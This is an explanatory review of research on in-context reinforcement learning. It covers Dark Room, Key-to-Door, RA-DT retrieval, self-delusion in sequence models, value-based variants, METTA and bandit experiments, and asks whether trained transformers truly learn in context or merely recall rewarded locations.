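The Hard version makes the goal more difficult to find and easier to exploit. It has 288 cells besides the centre, so even a perfect search would take at least 15 episodes to check them all. But the farthest corner is 16 steps away and the goal gives a reward once per episode, so any route that reaches it within 20 steps gets the maximum return of 1. Since the agent always starts in the centre, it could repeat the actions of an earlier rewarded episode, including any detours.

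The exploration could also be quite crude. AD improved in Dark Room when Laskin and colleagues trained it with moderate label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting all its probability on one action. More random behaviour would help an agent that finds goals by wandering, but it might also help a more systematic explorer, so the finding is only weak evidence of crude exploration.

### Two places to remember

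Key-to-Door is a better test. The agent starts each episode in a random cell, so the actions that succeeded last time now lead somewhere else. As *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out, the agent also has to remember whether it has collected the key, because collecting it does not change the observation. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks appeared in training, yet AD came close to optimal on a test set of mostly new tasks.

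A longer version of the rule is still enough. The agent goes to the cell where it received the first reward in an earlier episode and, once rewarded there, goes to the cell where it received the second. Two random cells in this room are 5.9 steps apart on average, so the trip from start to key to door takes about 12 steps on average and never more than 32. An episode lasts 50 steps, so an agent that remembers both cells can always collect the full return of 2.

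The tasks are also less varied than the figure of 6,561 makes them sound. With 2,000 tasks drawn at random, the key lies in each of the 81 cells about 25 times, and so does the door. A new task is a new pairing of familiar key and door locations, so an agent that handles the two locations separately does not have to generalise far.

Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of Key-to-Door tasks in training. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on the test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. A random set of 18 tasks would place the key in only about 16 different cells, whereas 151 tasks would cover about 69 cells and 1,212 would almost certainly cover all 81. One would expect these results if the model learns to return to remembered places and needs training on enough of them to do so reliably. But a general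 learning rule might also need many training tasks before it appeared, so these results don't rule one out.

Rewarding the key removes what would have been the hardest part of the problem. If only the door gave a reward, an agent new to this kind of task would have to discover that the door works only after a visit to another, seemingly worthless cell, which would require credit assignment over many steps. With a reward at each place, the agent has two simple recall problems, and its training histories already contain the order in which to solve them.

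Watermaze makes recall harder because the agent sees images instead of coordinates. It has to work out from them where it was when the reward arrived and then find its way back. This takes impressive perception and navigation, but the agent still needs only one fact about the task from its context, the location of the platform. It always starts from the centre.

### Experts that never had to search

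ED's failure seems to count against Marks's argument. ED's transformer had the same context window as AD's, and its training records were full of agents walking to goals, so one might expect it to have learned such a simple rule.

Laskin and colleagues explain the failure by a lack of exploration. An expert has already learned where the goal is, so expert records contain no searching. ED has to search first at test time, but it was trained on no examples of searching. They attribute ED's slight improvement in Key-to-Door to the random starts, which sometimes put the agent next to the key.

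Marks agreed about exploration and added that every episode in the expert records succeeds, so a model trained on them has no chance to learn that it should act differently after an episode without reward. Marks guessed that ED picks a goal position familiar from training, walks there, and repeats this every episode. Such a walk passes through between five and six cells on average, counting the start, so it would cross a randomly placed goal only about one time in fifteen.

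This guess is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' account of learning from experts. Expert episodes always end at the goal, so a model trained on them can learn to return to wherever the last episode ended, even when that episode was the model's own and it failed to reach the goal.

The comparison therefore shows that a long window is not enough and that the content of the records matters. It does not help determine what AD learned, because learning histories contain both searching and failure and could equally teach the two-part rule or something more general.

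### Starting from a partial demonstration

Another experiment is harder to explain with the two-part rule. Laskin and colleagues prefilled the context window with part of a source agent's history on a held-out Dark Room task. They took these partial demonstrations from different stages of training, from nearly random to nearly expert. ED improved slightly on the demonstrated behaviour and then plateaued. AD kept improving until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the demonstration was better.

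A half-trained source agent reaches the goal at least some of the time, so its record should contain a reward. An agent with the bare rule would then walk straight to the goal in its first episode instead of improving gradually. Averaging across runs might explain the gradual improvement, because weak demonstrations contain a reward less often, so more of the runs that begin with them must start with a search. Curves for single runs could settle this, since the bare rule implies one sudden jump in each.

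Marks's richer version of the rule, in which the agent acts about as competently as it appears to have acted in recent episodes, predicts gradual improvement even in single runs. But this version is much closer to what Laskin and colleagues proposed, because a model that judges how good the recent episodes were and then does slightly better is doing a kind of policy improvement. The remaining disagreement is whether the model could do this for anything other than walking to a fixed place.

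Later evidence also favours the richer version over the bare rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained AD in Dark Room and observed that its return sometimes dropped sharply after it had learned a task. After one bad episode, it often did worse for several more and recovered slowly. This slow recovery fits an agent that bases its actions on the quality of its recent play. An agent that looked up the last rewarded cell would recover at once, as long as that cell was still in its window.

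To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues measured the source agent's average return at each stage of its training, and trained the transformer to predict that number as well as the next action. At test time they wrote the prediction into the context after every step, which gave the agent a running estimate of its own performance that did not depend on the last episode alone. They also trained agents in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with walls, lava, keys and doors. Drops in return between episodes were rarer with the estimate on five of the six types of task. The change was largest on Unlock, where the agent has to open a locked door. The return fell by at least 5% from one episode to the next in 4.9% of AD's episodes, but in only 0.2% of episodes with the estimate.

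Zhang and colleagues see AD as doing something like policy-gradient learning, which makes an action more likely when high returns follow it. On this view, a single unlucky episode misleads the agent because returns are noisy. They call this a working interpretation and do not claim that the transformer literally performs policy-gradient updates.

Attention patterns have not settled the question either. Laskin and colleagues plotted where their Key-to-Door models attended after 200 steps and after 1,900, and found that the models drew on several past episodes when choosing an action. Both a model that looks up rewarded cells and one that runs a learning algorithm would do that. In *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Levoso Fernández proposed training small AD models and working out their internal mechanism. One aim was to test whether Marks was right that the models explore by imitating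 an incompetent agent, and whether the answer changes with model size or the number of tasks.

### Replies to the objection

Readers who discussed the objection online mostly accepted its account of Dark Room but disagreed about how much it mattered. One considered the tasks a first step and expected later work to widen their range. For this reader, the interesting question was how well a transformer can do reinforcement learning in context after being trained for it. The same reader thought some distillation of an algorithm might be happening even if a simpler explanation also fits the results.

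Marks answered that the window limits what such agents can do. A few recent episodes are enough when one success reveals everything about the task. In a large environment where actions have random effects, an agent has to see many outcomes of the same action to estimate its effects, and the early outcomes drop out of the window before the agent has seen enough. Marks suspected that the tasks had been selected to suit small windows. This is partly true by Laskin and colleagues' own account, since they required short episodes. Two years later, after context windows had grown, Marks still expected in-context reinforcement learning to add very little to what models gain from ordinary training.

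Another reader found the result unsurprising whichever explanation was correct. Sequence models can imitate many kinds of agents, including agents that optimise something, so they should be able to roughly imitate a learning algorithm. This reader would not have changed their mind much even if the experiments had shown a good learning algorithm inside the transformer.

A third reader asked why AD improved much faster than its source agents, when a faithful imitator of their learning histories should improve as slowly as they did. The reader suggested that copying a successful episode is so easy that it dominates the model's behaviour.

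Laskin and colleagues attribute AD's speed to how they recorded the data. A3C learns from 100 copies of the agent at once, but each history records only one copy, so the agent appears to improve quickly for the number of steps recorded. When the source algorithm ran only one copy, they also got faster learning by keeping every tenth episode, which reduced 2,000 episodes to 200. Recall would also speed up learning, because an agent that can read the goal's position from its context window needs to find the goal only once, while the source algorithm needs many small weight updates before it walks there reliably. The two explanations are compatible, so AD's speed is not good evidence for a sophisticated algorithm.

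### Moving to a different kind of task

Marks would have counted it as strong evidence for a mesa-optimizer if an AD agent trained on Dark Room had learned, in context, a task that involved collecting keys and unlocking boxes. The Key-to-Door result does not qualify, because that model was trained on Key-to-Door.

Testing a Dark Room model in Key-to-Door would come close. The two-part rule predicts that the agent would find the key, collect a reward of 1 and stay there, because the goal in Dark Room keeps giving reward, so its return would level off near 1. To get close to 2, the agent would have to notice that the cell had stopped giving reward, look elsewhere, and remember in later episodes to visit both places in the right order. The experimenter would also have to start the agent in the centre, as in its training, so that unfamiliar starting cells did not affect the result.

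Much of the later work in these rooms has tested agents only on new positions in the same kind of task they trained on. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 6,233 of the 6,561 key-and-door pairs for training and the remaining 328 for testing. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) used 80 of the 100 goals in a ten-by-ten room for training and the other 20 for testing. An agent that remembers where it found reward would do well on both.

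*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) tested a transformer on 50 Frozen Lake maps that were larger than those in training. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal on a grid without falling through holes in the ice. The agent had only limited success and did worse than on maps of familiar size, but it improved with practice. Remembering the goal's position would not be enough, because the agent also needs a safe route. However, it could still succeed by remembering which squares were holes, and the rules of the game had not changed.

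Zhang and colleagues came closer to Marks's test. They trained agents on six types of Minigrid task together and tried them on four types absent from training. One was DoorKey, in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. AD and related methods transferred to the new types to some extent, and the version with the added estimate of competence adapted faster and reached higher returns.

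DoorKey is a much bigger change than a new goal position, but two of the six training types already involved unlocking doors, and several involved crossing a room to a goal. DoorKey combines these skills in a new order. Minigrid also shows the agent nearby objects, so it can recognise a key or a door without first discovering by trial and error that the object matters. A Dark Room agent would not have this help with its first key. Zhang and colleagues define learning to learn as improvement from earlier to later episodes with frozen weights, and an agent that only remembered where the key was would also meet that definition.

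## A retrieval agent that improved in grid worlds but not in robotics or video games

In 2024 Schmied and colleagues extended tests of in-context agents from small grid worlds to simulated robots and video games. Their agent, the Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer (RA-DT), improved with practice in every kind of grid world they tried. On new robot tasks and new games, neither RA-DT nor any agent they compared it with improved from one episode to the next. Perhaps the agents had never learned to learn, or perhaps using their history offered little benefit on the harder tasks.

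### How the agent stores and retrieves experience

RA-DT builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states, actions and rewards and from one more number, the return-to-go. This is the reward still to come in the episode:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

During training, the return comes from the recording. At test time nobody knows it yet, so the experimenter supplies a high value, and the model predicts actions that would usually precede a return that high.

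RA-DT adds an external memory that the agent searches as it acts. It needs only the last 50 to 100 steps in its window, while the other agents in the grid worlds held two whole episodes. The memory works in four steps:

1. **Store.** After each episode, the program cuts the record into short stretches. An embedding model turns each stretch into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as its address. The stored item also includes the steps that followed, so the agent can later see where a course of action led.
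2. **Retrieve.** The program embeds the agent's most recent steps in the same way and finds the 50 stored stretches with the most similar vectors.
3. **Reweight.** Each of the 50 receives a score, $s = s_{\text{similarity}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{utility}}$, with both parts scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The program keeps the stretch with the highest score, or the best four in the robot tasks.
4. **Feed in.** Extra layers in the transformer, called cross-attention layers, let the current sequence draw on the retrieved stretch. The transformer then predicts the next action.

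The embedding model can be a Decision Transformer trained on the same environment or BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two worked about equally well.

The meaning of "utility" changes between training and testing. During training, the memory holds recordings from all the training tasks, and a stretch has a utility of 1 if it comes from the current task and 0 otherwise. At test time, the memory starts empty and fills with the agent's own episodes on the new task. A stretch's utility is then the total return of the episode it came from.

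### A hand-written rule does some of the learning

Schmied and colleagues wrote this preference for high-return episodes into the program, so the network did not learn it. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the memory holds two candidates, one with a similarity of 0.9 from an episode without reward and one with a similarity of 0.5 from the best episode so far. They score 0.9 and 1.5, so the network receives only the second.

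A network that copied whatever it retrieved would therefore improve with practice, since the rule would supply it with better and better episodes. Comparing past attempts by their reward is central to reinforcement learning, and here a fixed formula does much of that comparison. When Schmied and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, performance declined.

In one Dark Room example, the retrieved stretch ended at the goal, and the agent imitated its first actions before choosing its own way there. In another, the retrieved stretch ended elsewhere, and the agent took a different route. Pure copying would not produce the second behaviour, so the network does contribute something. But both examples fit Marks's two-part rule for Dark Room.

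### Rooms and mazes

The agent took the test described earlier, with 40 episodes on each of 20 new goals, in rooms of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 40 by 20 cells. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced the training records. The agent started in a corner, and episodes in the smallest room lasted 100 steps. A perfect agent would search the whole room in its first episode and walk straight to the goal in the other 39.

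RA-DT came close to the best possible score in the smallest room. It also scored highest in the two larger rooms, though well short of the optimum. PPO had not mastered those rooms, so the training records contained fewer examples of good play. Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) made little progress there in 40 episodes. In the smallest room, however, both kept improving towards the optimum when Schmied and colleagues gave them 200 episodes, so part of RA-DT's lead was that it improved faster. The plain Decision Transformer did not improve at all, which suggests that RA-DT's gains came from the retrieved experience. The Key-Door results were similar.

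In MazeRunner, a harder environment, the agent moves through a 15-by-15 maze and senses its coordinates and its distance from the nearest walls. It must reach one, two or three goals in the right order within 400 steps, and each goal gives a reward of 1. Schmied and colleagues trained agents on 100 mazes and tested them on 20 others for 30 episodes each. Only RA-DT improved over those episodes. Its average reward was about 0.65 in the training mazes and 0.4 in the new ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the small number of training mazes.

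Remembering the goal's coordinates, the simplest form of recall, is not enough in MazeRunner, because the agent also needs a way round the walls. But every episode starts from the same place, so an agent that has reached the goal once can repeat its route. The retrieval rule favours episodes in which the agent reached the goal. The agent's improvement could therefore come from replaying its best past attempt.

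### Flat curves on new robot tasks and games

The other three benchmarks held out whole tasks instead of new positions or layouts:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Moves objects with a robot arm | 45 | 5, including locking a door and closing a box |
| DMControl | Balances, walks or reaches with various simulated bodies | 11 | 5, including walking |
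| Procgen | Plays video games with computer-generated levels | 12 | 4 |

The agents had 30 episodes on each new task, and none improved over those episodes. RA-DT still had the highest average score on all three sets of new tasks. In DMControl, where the maximum is 1,000, it averaged 444, compared with 311 for the plain Decision Transformer. Most of that difference came from one task, making a two-legged body walk, on which RA-DT scored 878 and the Decision Transformer 189. The training tasks had included standing and running with the same body. An agent can use skills from training in its first episode, which raises its average without any learning during the test.

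The flat curves may mean that the agents never acquired a general way of learning, or that their training did little to encourage the use of earlier episodes. Schmied and colleagues describe these environments as fully observable, meaning that the current observation already contains what the agent needs to know. If a model can predict the recorded action from the current screen, earlier episodes add little to its predictions during training.

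The Procgen results favour the second reading. The curves were flat even on the training games and on levels from the training set, so a failure to generalise cannot fully explain them. The agents also had room to improve. On a familiar level of Heist, AD scored 0 and the plain Decision Transformer scored 10. AD had not learned to use earlier episodes, although they could have helped and its training contexts had always included another attempt at the same level. On this account, the agents failed to learn to learn because visible tasks seldom required it, so both readings are partly right.

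Meta-World fits the second reading less well. Schmied and colleagues removed the goal's coordinates from the observation at test time to force the agents to adapt, and kept objects and goals in place from one episode to the next. The in-context methods improved slightly on the 45 training tasks, so they could make some use of their history there, but this ability did not carry over to the new tasks.

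The training data weakens even that conclusion. In the Meta-World recordings, the objects and goals moved after every episode, so an earlier episode could not reveal where the current goal was. Carrying a goal's position from one episode to the next therefore would not have helped the models during training, but the test required it. Meta-World also gives more reward as the arm gets closer to success, so an agent could in principle locate a hidden goal within a single episode. A plot of return against episodes would not show this.

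### Why these tasks cannot separate memory from learning

An agent without memory must fail in Dark Room, and, as Marks argued, remembering one position is enough to succeed. In a fully visible task, an agent with the right skills succeeds without memory, so its performance curve is flat from the start. A rising curve therefore shows that the agent needed and used information from its history, while a flat curve may mean only that the history contained no useful additional information. Schmied and colleagues conclude that future experiments should separate memory from meta-learning.

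To do so, a task must hide something that the agent cannot recover by returning to a place or repeating a route. ColorGrid comes closer to this. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gave every cell of a grid its own hidden reward and scrambled the positions that the agent observes. The agent starts each episode in a random cell, and when it moves to a neighbouring cell, its apparent position jumps to an unrelated part of the grid. Knowing the apparent position of the best cell does not tell the agent how to get there, so it has to work out which cells are neighbours. A version of RL² managed this on new scramblings and new rewards once its training had covered enough of both. But every task in ColorGrid is a scrambled grid, so the agent may have learned only how to solve that kind of task.

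### Mistaking one's own moves for evidence

In some failed Dark Room episodes, RA-DT moved back and forth along the same few cells until time ran out. Schmied and colleagues call this a delusion, a term they take from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). It is the error mentioned earlier, in which a model trained on experts' records treats its own choices as if an expert had made them.

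In a hypothetical corridor, a goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The training recordings come from actors who know where the goal is and walk to it 90% of the time. A model trained to predict their moves learns, correctly, that a walk to the left is strong evidence of a goal on the left.

Now the model has to act in a new corridor. It has no evidence yet, so it gives each direction a probability of one half and happens to go left. It then treats this random move as if an informed actor had made it, and infers that the goal is probably on the left.

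The error can survive failure. Suppose that rewards are unreliable, and the correct end pays on 60% of visits while the wrong end pays on 40%. The model goes left and receives nothing. Its odds for left against right become

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{left})}{\Pr(\text{right})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 6.$$

The first fraction comes from the move and the second from the missing reward. The model now assigns a probability of 6/7 to the goal being at the left end, and it goes left again with probability 0.79. A second failure on the left raises the odds that the goal is there to 36 to 1, and each further failure raises them again.

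The cure is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. An intervention, written $do(a)$, is an action that someone sets without knowing the hidden fact. If $\theta$ is the goal's position, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$
$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

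The second leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence from the choice itself. In the corridor, the odds after one failure on the left are then 0.4/0.6, so the left end has a probability of 40%. The model goes left next time with probability 0.42.

Ortega and colleagues simulated both kinds of update on a bandit with five arms. The expert in their model picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. If the model counts its own choices as evidence, an unrewarded pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best, relative to any other arm, by $(0.6/0.1)\times(0.25/0.75)=2$. In one such run of 20 pulls, the model pulled the same bad arm 19 times and collected five rewards. In another, it pulled a different bad arm 14 times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it chose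 the best arm for at least four of the last five pulls in all three runs. Six short runs prove little, but the doubling explains why the model kept pulling bad arms.

### Which training methods invite the error

A model can learn the correct update if it chooses its own actions during training. In each situation it reaches, an expert who knows the task shows what they would have done. The model is penalized for giving the expert's action a low probability, but its own action goes into the context. Because its own actions were uninformed, it learns not to treat them as evidence about the task.

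Recordings alone do not allow this, because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a task with a different goal. Ortega and colleagues showed that collecting more recordings would not help and left the problem open.

The theory implies that RL² should be safe, because all the actions in its context are its own from the start of training. DPT should be fairly safe when its contexts come from random moves, because those moves carry no information about the goal and the expert's information appears only in the label. AD and RA-DT are at greater risk. The PPO agents that generated RA-DT's training data started without information about the goal but later encoded it in their weights. Their actions in a 50-step window can therefore reflect thousands of earlier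 steps outside the model's context. Extending the window back to the start of the source agent's training would remove most of this hidden information.

Asking a model for a high return can cause a similar error. In the smallest Dark Room, a return of 95 in 100 steps is possible only if the goal is about five steps from the start. A model given a target of 95 may therefore act as if the goal were nearby. Schmied and colleagues found that drawing a new target before every episode worked better than using a fixed one, and suspected that a fixed target biased the agent towards particular goal positions. Ortega and colleagues had warned of this problem three years earlier, explaining that choosing a desired result is an action and provides no evidence about the task.

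It is less clear whether self-delusion caused the repeated moves in Dark Room. An unrewarded visit to a cell there proves that the goal is elsewhere, so a perfect predictor would give that cell zero probability. The false inference may instead be about what kind of agent is acting. The training records include clumsy early play, so an agent that has just gone back and forth resembles one that will do so again. The agent may also simply be copying. Schmied and colleagues noticed that retrieving very similar stretches of play during training encouraged copying, so they removed near-duplicates from the memory. No experiment has separated these explanations in RA-DT.

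Self-delusion is a poor explanation for the flat curves in Procgen, because the model's own moves cannot mislead it about the task when the screen already shows which task it is.

A cruder fix is to leave actions out of the evidence. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that infers the task from states and rewards alone, and reports faster adaptation and better generalisation on a ten-task version of Meta-World. Successive states can still reveal which way the agent moved, so some of the misleading evidence may remain.

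### Learning what actions are worth

Schmied and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to train the network to estimate the value of each action. The value $Q$ is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the value of the best next action:

$$Q(C_t,o_t,a_t)\;\to\; r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(C_{t+1},o_{t+1},a').$$

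Here $C_t$ is the context and $o_t$ is the current observation. The agent picks the action with the highest value. This network learns to assign low values to the mistakes in its training data, whereas AD learns to reproduce them.

In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) kept AD's transformer but replaced its training target with Q-learning, and tested the change on more than 150 datasets. In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, plain Q-learning scored 17% higher than AD on new goals. A variant that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data scored 29% higher.

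The value-learning agents' advantage was clearest with poor data. When trained only on the first third of the learning histories, AD never got above 40% of an expert's score, and all the value-learning agents did much better. AD was competitive when trained on the last third, where the source agents already played well. In XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with many different sets of rules, the best value-learning agent scored 0.46 and AD scored 0.22.

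Tarasov and colleagues also shuffled the episodes, which removes the gradual improvement that AD is supposed to imitate. The value-learning agents still beat AD in all but one comparison. In-context improvement in these rooms therefore does not depend on copying another learner's progress. But a higher score there may only mean that the agent is better at finding and revisiting a goal.

One of their experiments resembles the rewired controls described earlier. They trained agents on two versions of a 19-by-19 Dark Room with different controls, so that the same action might move the agent in opposite directions. Then they tested the agents in a room where each half used a different one of these sets of controls. An agent that had learned to identify a single set of controls and stick with it would struggle. All the agents did worse in the divided room than in either ordinary version, although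 value learning made the drop smaller. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that their method does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar dynamics.

Learning values from recordings may not remove self-delusion either. The network no longer imitates the next action, but the earlier actions in its training contexts still come from agents that may have known the goal. It can learn to treat those actions as evidence about the goal when it estimates values, and then mistakenly treat its own actions the same way.

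Tests of value-based methods on Meta-World have mostly trained and tested agents on the same type of task. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) used 45 variations of a task for training and five for testing. Zhang and colleagues, who trained AD to predict its own level of competence, used two tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object. Success in these tests shows that an agent can handle a new object or goal position. The five held-out tasks on which RA-DT failed, by contrast, were new types of task.

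### METTA and new types of robot task

In *METTA* (October 2026), Najar, Hasani and colleagues reported an agent that did succeed on new types of task. After training on either 10 or 45 Meta-World task families, it achieved success rates above 50% on the held-out families, up to about 40 percentage points higher than earlier methods. The agent learned through its own actions, as in RL², so its training contexts contained no recordings of better-informed agents.

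METTA changes some of its weights by gradient descent during the test. Within each episode, its memory is a small neural network with weights $M$. At every step, the agent derives two vectors from its latest experience, $k$ and $v$, and adjusts the memory so that it predicts one from the other:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\left\lVert f_M(k_t)-v_t\right\rVert^2.$$

These fast weights reset at the beginning of every episode. All the other weights, including those used to choose actions, stay fixed. The agent saves a summary of each finished episode in a separate store and attends to these summaries later.

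Run and Ding's definition excludes agents that fine-tune their weights during the test, so METTA is a borderline case. Its update trains the memory to predict $v$, not to raise the return directly, and reward enters only as part of the input. The update also resembles an ordinary memory operation. If $f_M(k)$ is $Mk$ and the memory starts at zero, one gradient step gives $M=\eta\, v k^{\top}$, which is, up to scaling, what some simplified forms of attention add to their memory at each step.

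When Najar and colleagues switched off the gradient updates, success on the new families in the ten-family version barely changed, so the updates do not explain the main result. The store of episode summaries mattered more. Without it, the agent's success rate on those families was only about 0.3. But this version of the agent was also trained without the store, so some of the difference may come from poorer training.

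The goals were also visible in these tests. According to Najar and colleagues, the agent mainly had to identify the type of task. It had never trained on the new types, but its internal representations of them were close to those of related training tasks, which suggests that it reused familiar skills.

Gradient updates helped when the agent had to discover the goal. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the full agent succeeded far more often in its first episode than the version without updates, and it was still ahead after 25 episodes. Turning off the updates also caused a large drop in performance in PointMaze, where the agent receives a reward only when it reaches a hidden goal. Both tests used familiar types of task with new goals or starting points.

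The PointMaze results also help explain why agents repeat themselves. TrMRL, one of the transformers compared, visited exactly the same cells in consecutive episodes. It had learned from its own trial and error, so it could not have learned to trust informed actors. Najar and colleagues attribute the repetition to poor use of earlier episodes. An agent that ignores its history and always chooses its most likely action will retrace its steps even without delusion.

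A month later, Grigsby and colleagues got the opposite result on new types of Meta-World task. They hid the goals from their agent, which learned action values partly from its own experience. It matched an established method on the 45 training families but failed on all five held-out ones. When it followed rewards as RL² does, it largely repeated its first attempt. The visible goals in METTA's tests may explain some of the difference, but the two projects also used different robot arms, simulators and training methods.

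The agent that Grigsby and colleagues built has a second way of using rewards. During training it learns a whole range of behaviours, each labelled by a vector $z$ and suited to a different reward. At test time, a regression finds the vector that best fits the rewards $r_i$ received in states $s_i$:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i\left(r_i-\phi(s_i)^{\top}z\right)^2,$$

where $\phi$ is a learned description of each state. The agent then behaves as $z^*$ prescribes. This also failed on the five new families. Grigsby and colleagues then changed the reward in all 50 environments, so that the arm only had to reach a hidden point near places it had already visited while exploring. With the regression, the agent kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task on which it had trained. Without it, success stayed near chance. The agent could therefore pursue an unfamiliar reward when it already had the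 necessary movements, but, as with RA-DT's retrieval rule, the step that turned rewards into better behaviour was one that the researchers had written by hand.

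## Bandits: comparing agents with known learning rules

The flat curves in robotics and video games were hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what an ideal learner would have done there. Bandit results are easier to interpret because researchers have studied the problem since the 1930s and have several rules that provably come close to the best possible performance. An experimenter can give such a rule and a trained agent the same record of pulls and rewards and compare their next choices. Bandits also involve no navigation, so navigation skills stored in the weights cannot help. In Dark Room a single reward identifies the goal, but in a bandit it does not identify the best arm, because poor arms sometimes give rewards too.

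### Regret and the upper confidence bound

The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward an agent gives up by not always pulling the best arm. If $\mu^\star$ is the average payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_k}$ is that of the arm the agent pulls at step $k$, the regret after $K$ pulls is

$$\text{Regret}_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu^\star-\mu_{a_k}\right).$$

The formula for regret uses the arms' true averages, so a lucky run of rewards does not lower it. Regret grows at a steady rate for an agent that pulls at random, and more and more slowly for one that learns.

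The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) keeps regret low by giving a bonus to arms that the agent has rarely tried. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the agent pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{1/n_a},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. Suppose that arm A has paid 15 times in 25 pulls and arm B twice in 5. A scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the agent pulls B although A has the better average. If that pull pays nothing, B's score falls to 0.33 + 0.41 = 0.74 and the agent goes back to A. In many versions the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of pulls, so the agent never abandons an arm for good.

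The rule needs very little memory and does not depend on the order of the pulls. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the required information as the current step number and, for each arm, the number of pulls and the sum of the rewards.

### Odd arms in training, even arms at evaluation

Laskin and colleagues used UCB as the source algorithm for AD on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered arms were the more rewarding ones 95% of the time. At evaluation, the even-numbered arms were more rewarding 95% of the time. The researchers scored each agent as

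$$\frac{r-r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{UCB}}-r_{\text{random}}},$$

so random pulling scores 0 and UCB scores 1. On bandits like those in training, both AD and RL² learned reliably, while the model trained on expert records did better than chance but poorly. On the even-arm bandits, AD came close to UCB, and the other two did not manage to learn.

An agent with a fixed preference for odd arms would have failed on the even-arm bandits, so AD must have used the rewards in its context. Copying the frequencies of past pulls would not have been enough either, because it does not improve performance on average.

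The even-arm bandits were probably more familiar to AD than they sound. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) repeated the design and described it in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*. In 95% of their training bandits, the odd arms had average payoffs between 0.5 and 1 and the even arms between 0 and 0.5. In the other 5%, these ranges were swapped. If the original design was the same, 5% of AD's training bandits also had better even arms.

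An agent that inferred its task over this family would begin with odds of 19 to 1 that the odd arms were good. A good arm gives a reward 75% of the time on average and a bad one 25%, so each new odd arm that gives no reward shifts the odds towards the even arms by a factor of three. After three such pulls, the odds favour the even arms by 27 to 19. The agent would therefore pass the test with most of the 100 pulls to spare. By the same argument, the agent with the highest possible reward in training would also have passed, so RL² had evidently not become that agent. The even arms were good in only a twentieth of its training bandits, so training rarely rewarded it for recovering from a bad start with the odd arms.

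AD had an advantage here because it was trained to imitate UCB, which chooses from the record alone. A perfect imitator of UCB would not use information about which arms are usually good. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved in *Transformers as Decision Makers* that, with enough data and a model class that contains a good enough imitator, AD's training yields a copy of the source algorithm whatever the mixture of training tasks. AD's success with the even arms is what one would expect from a fairly faithful copy.

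A much cruder rule would also have adapted, however. Suppose that an agent repeats its last pull if it paid and otherwise picks one of the ten arms at random, and that the arms' average payoffs $p_a$ are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the long run the agent's share of pulls on each arm is proportional to $1/(1-p_a)$, and its average reward per pull is

$$1-\frac{10}{\sum_a 1/(1-p_a)}\approx 0.77.$$

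Random pulling gives an average reward of 0.5 and the best arm gives 0.95, so an agent that remembers a single pull gets more than half of the possible gain, regardless of which arms are good. An agent that tried every arm a few times and then stayed with the one that had given the best results would probably do better still. AD's score suggests that it did more than remember its last pull, but total scores don't distinguish an imitation of UCB from a decent version of staying with the arm that had done best.

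Sinii and colleagues got a similar result with a modified AD, which they trained on records of Thompson sampling in 10,000 bandits with 4 to 20 arms. Their network represents every arm by a random vector that changes at each training step, which makes it harder to learn a preference for particular arms. It came close to Thompson sampling on even-arm bandits and did about as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with as many as 50 arms. They conclude from the similar regret curves that the network had learned a generic way of improving. But the rule of staying with an arm that gave a reward also works with any number of arms.

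### The claim that a DPT samples from a posterior

Lee and colleagues made a more exact claim about their Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Posterior sampling is the general form of Thompson sampling, for tasks with states as well as for bandits. The agent starts with a prior over tasks and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw one task at random from the current posterior.
2. Act for one episode in the way that would be optimal for that task.
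3. Update the posterior with what happened.

According to one theorem, a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) produces each run with the same probability as a posterior sampler whose prior is the distribution of training tasks.

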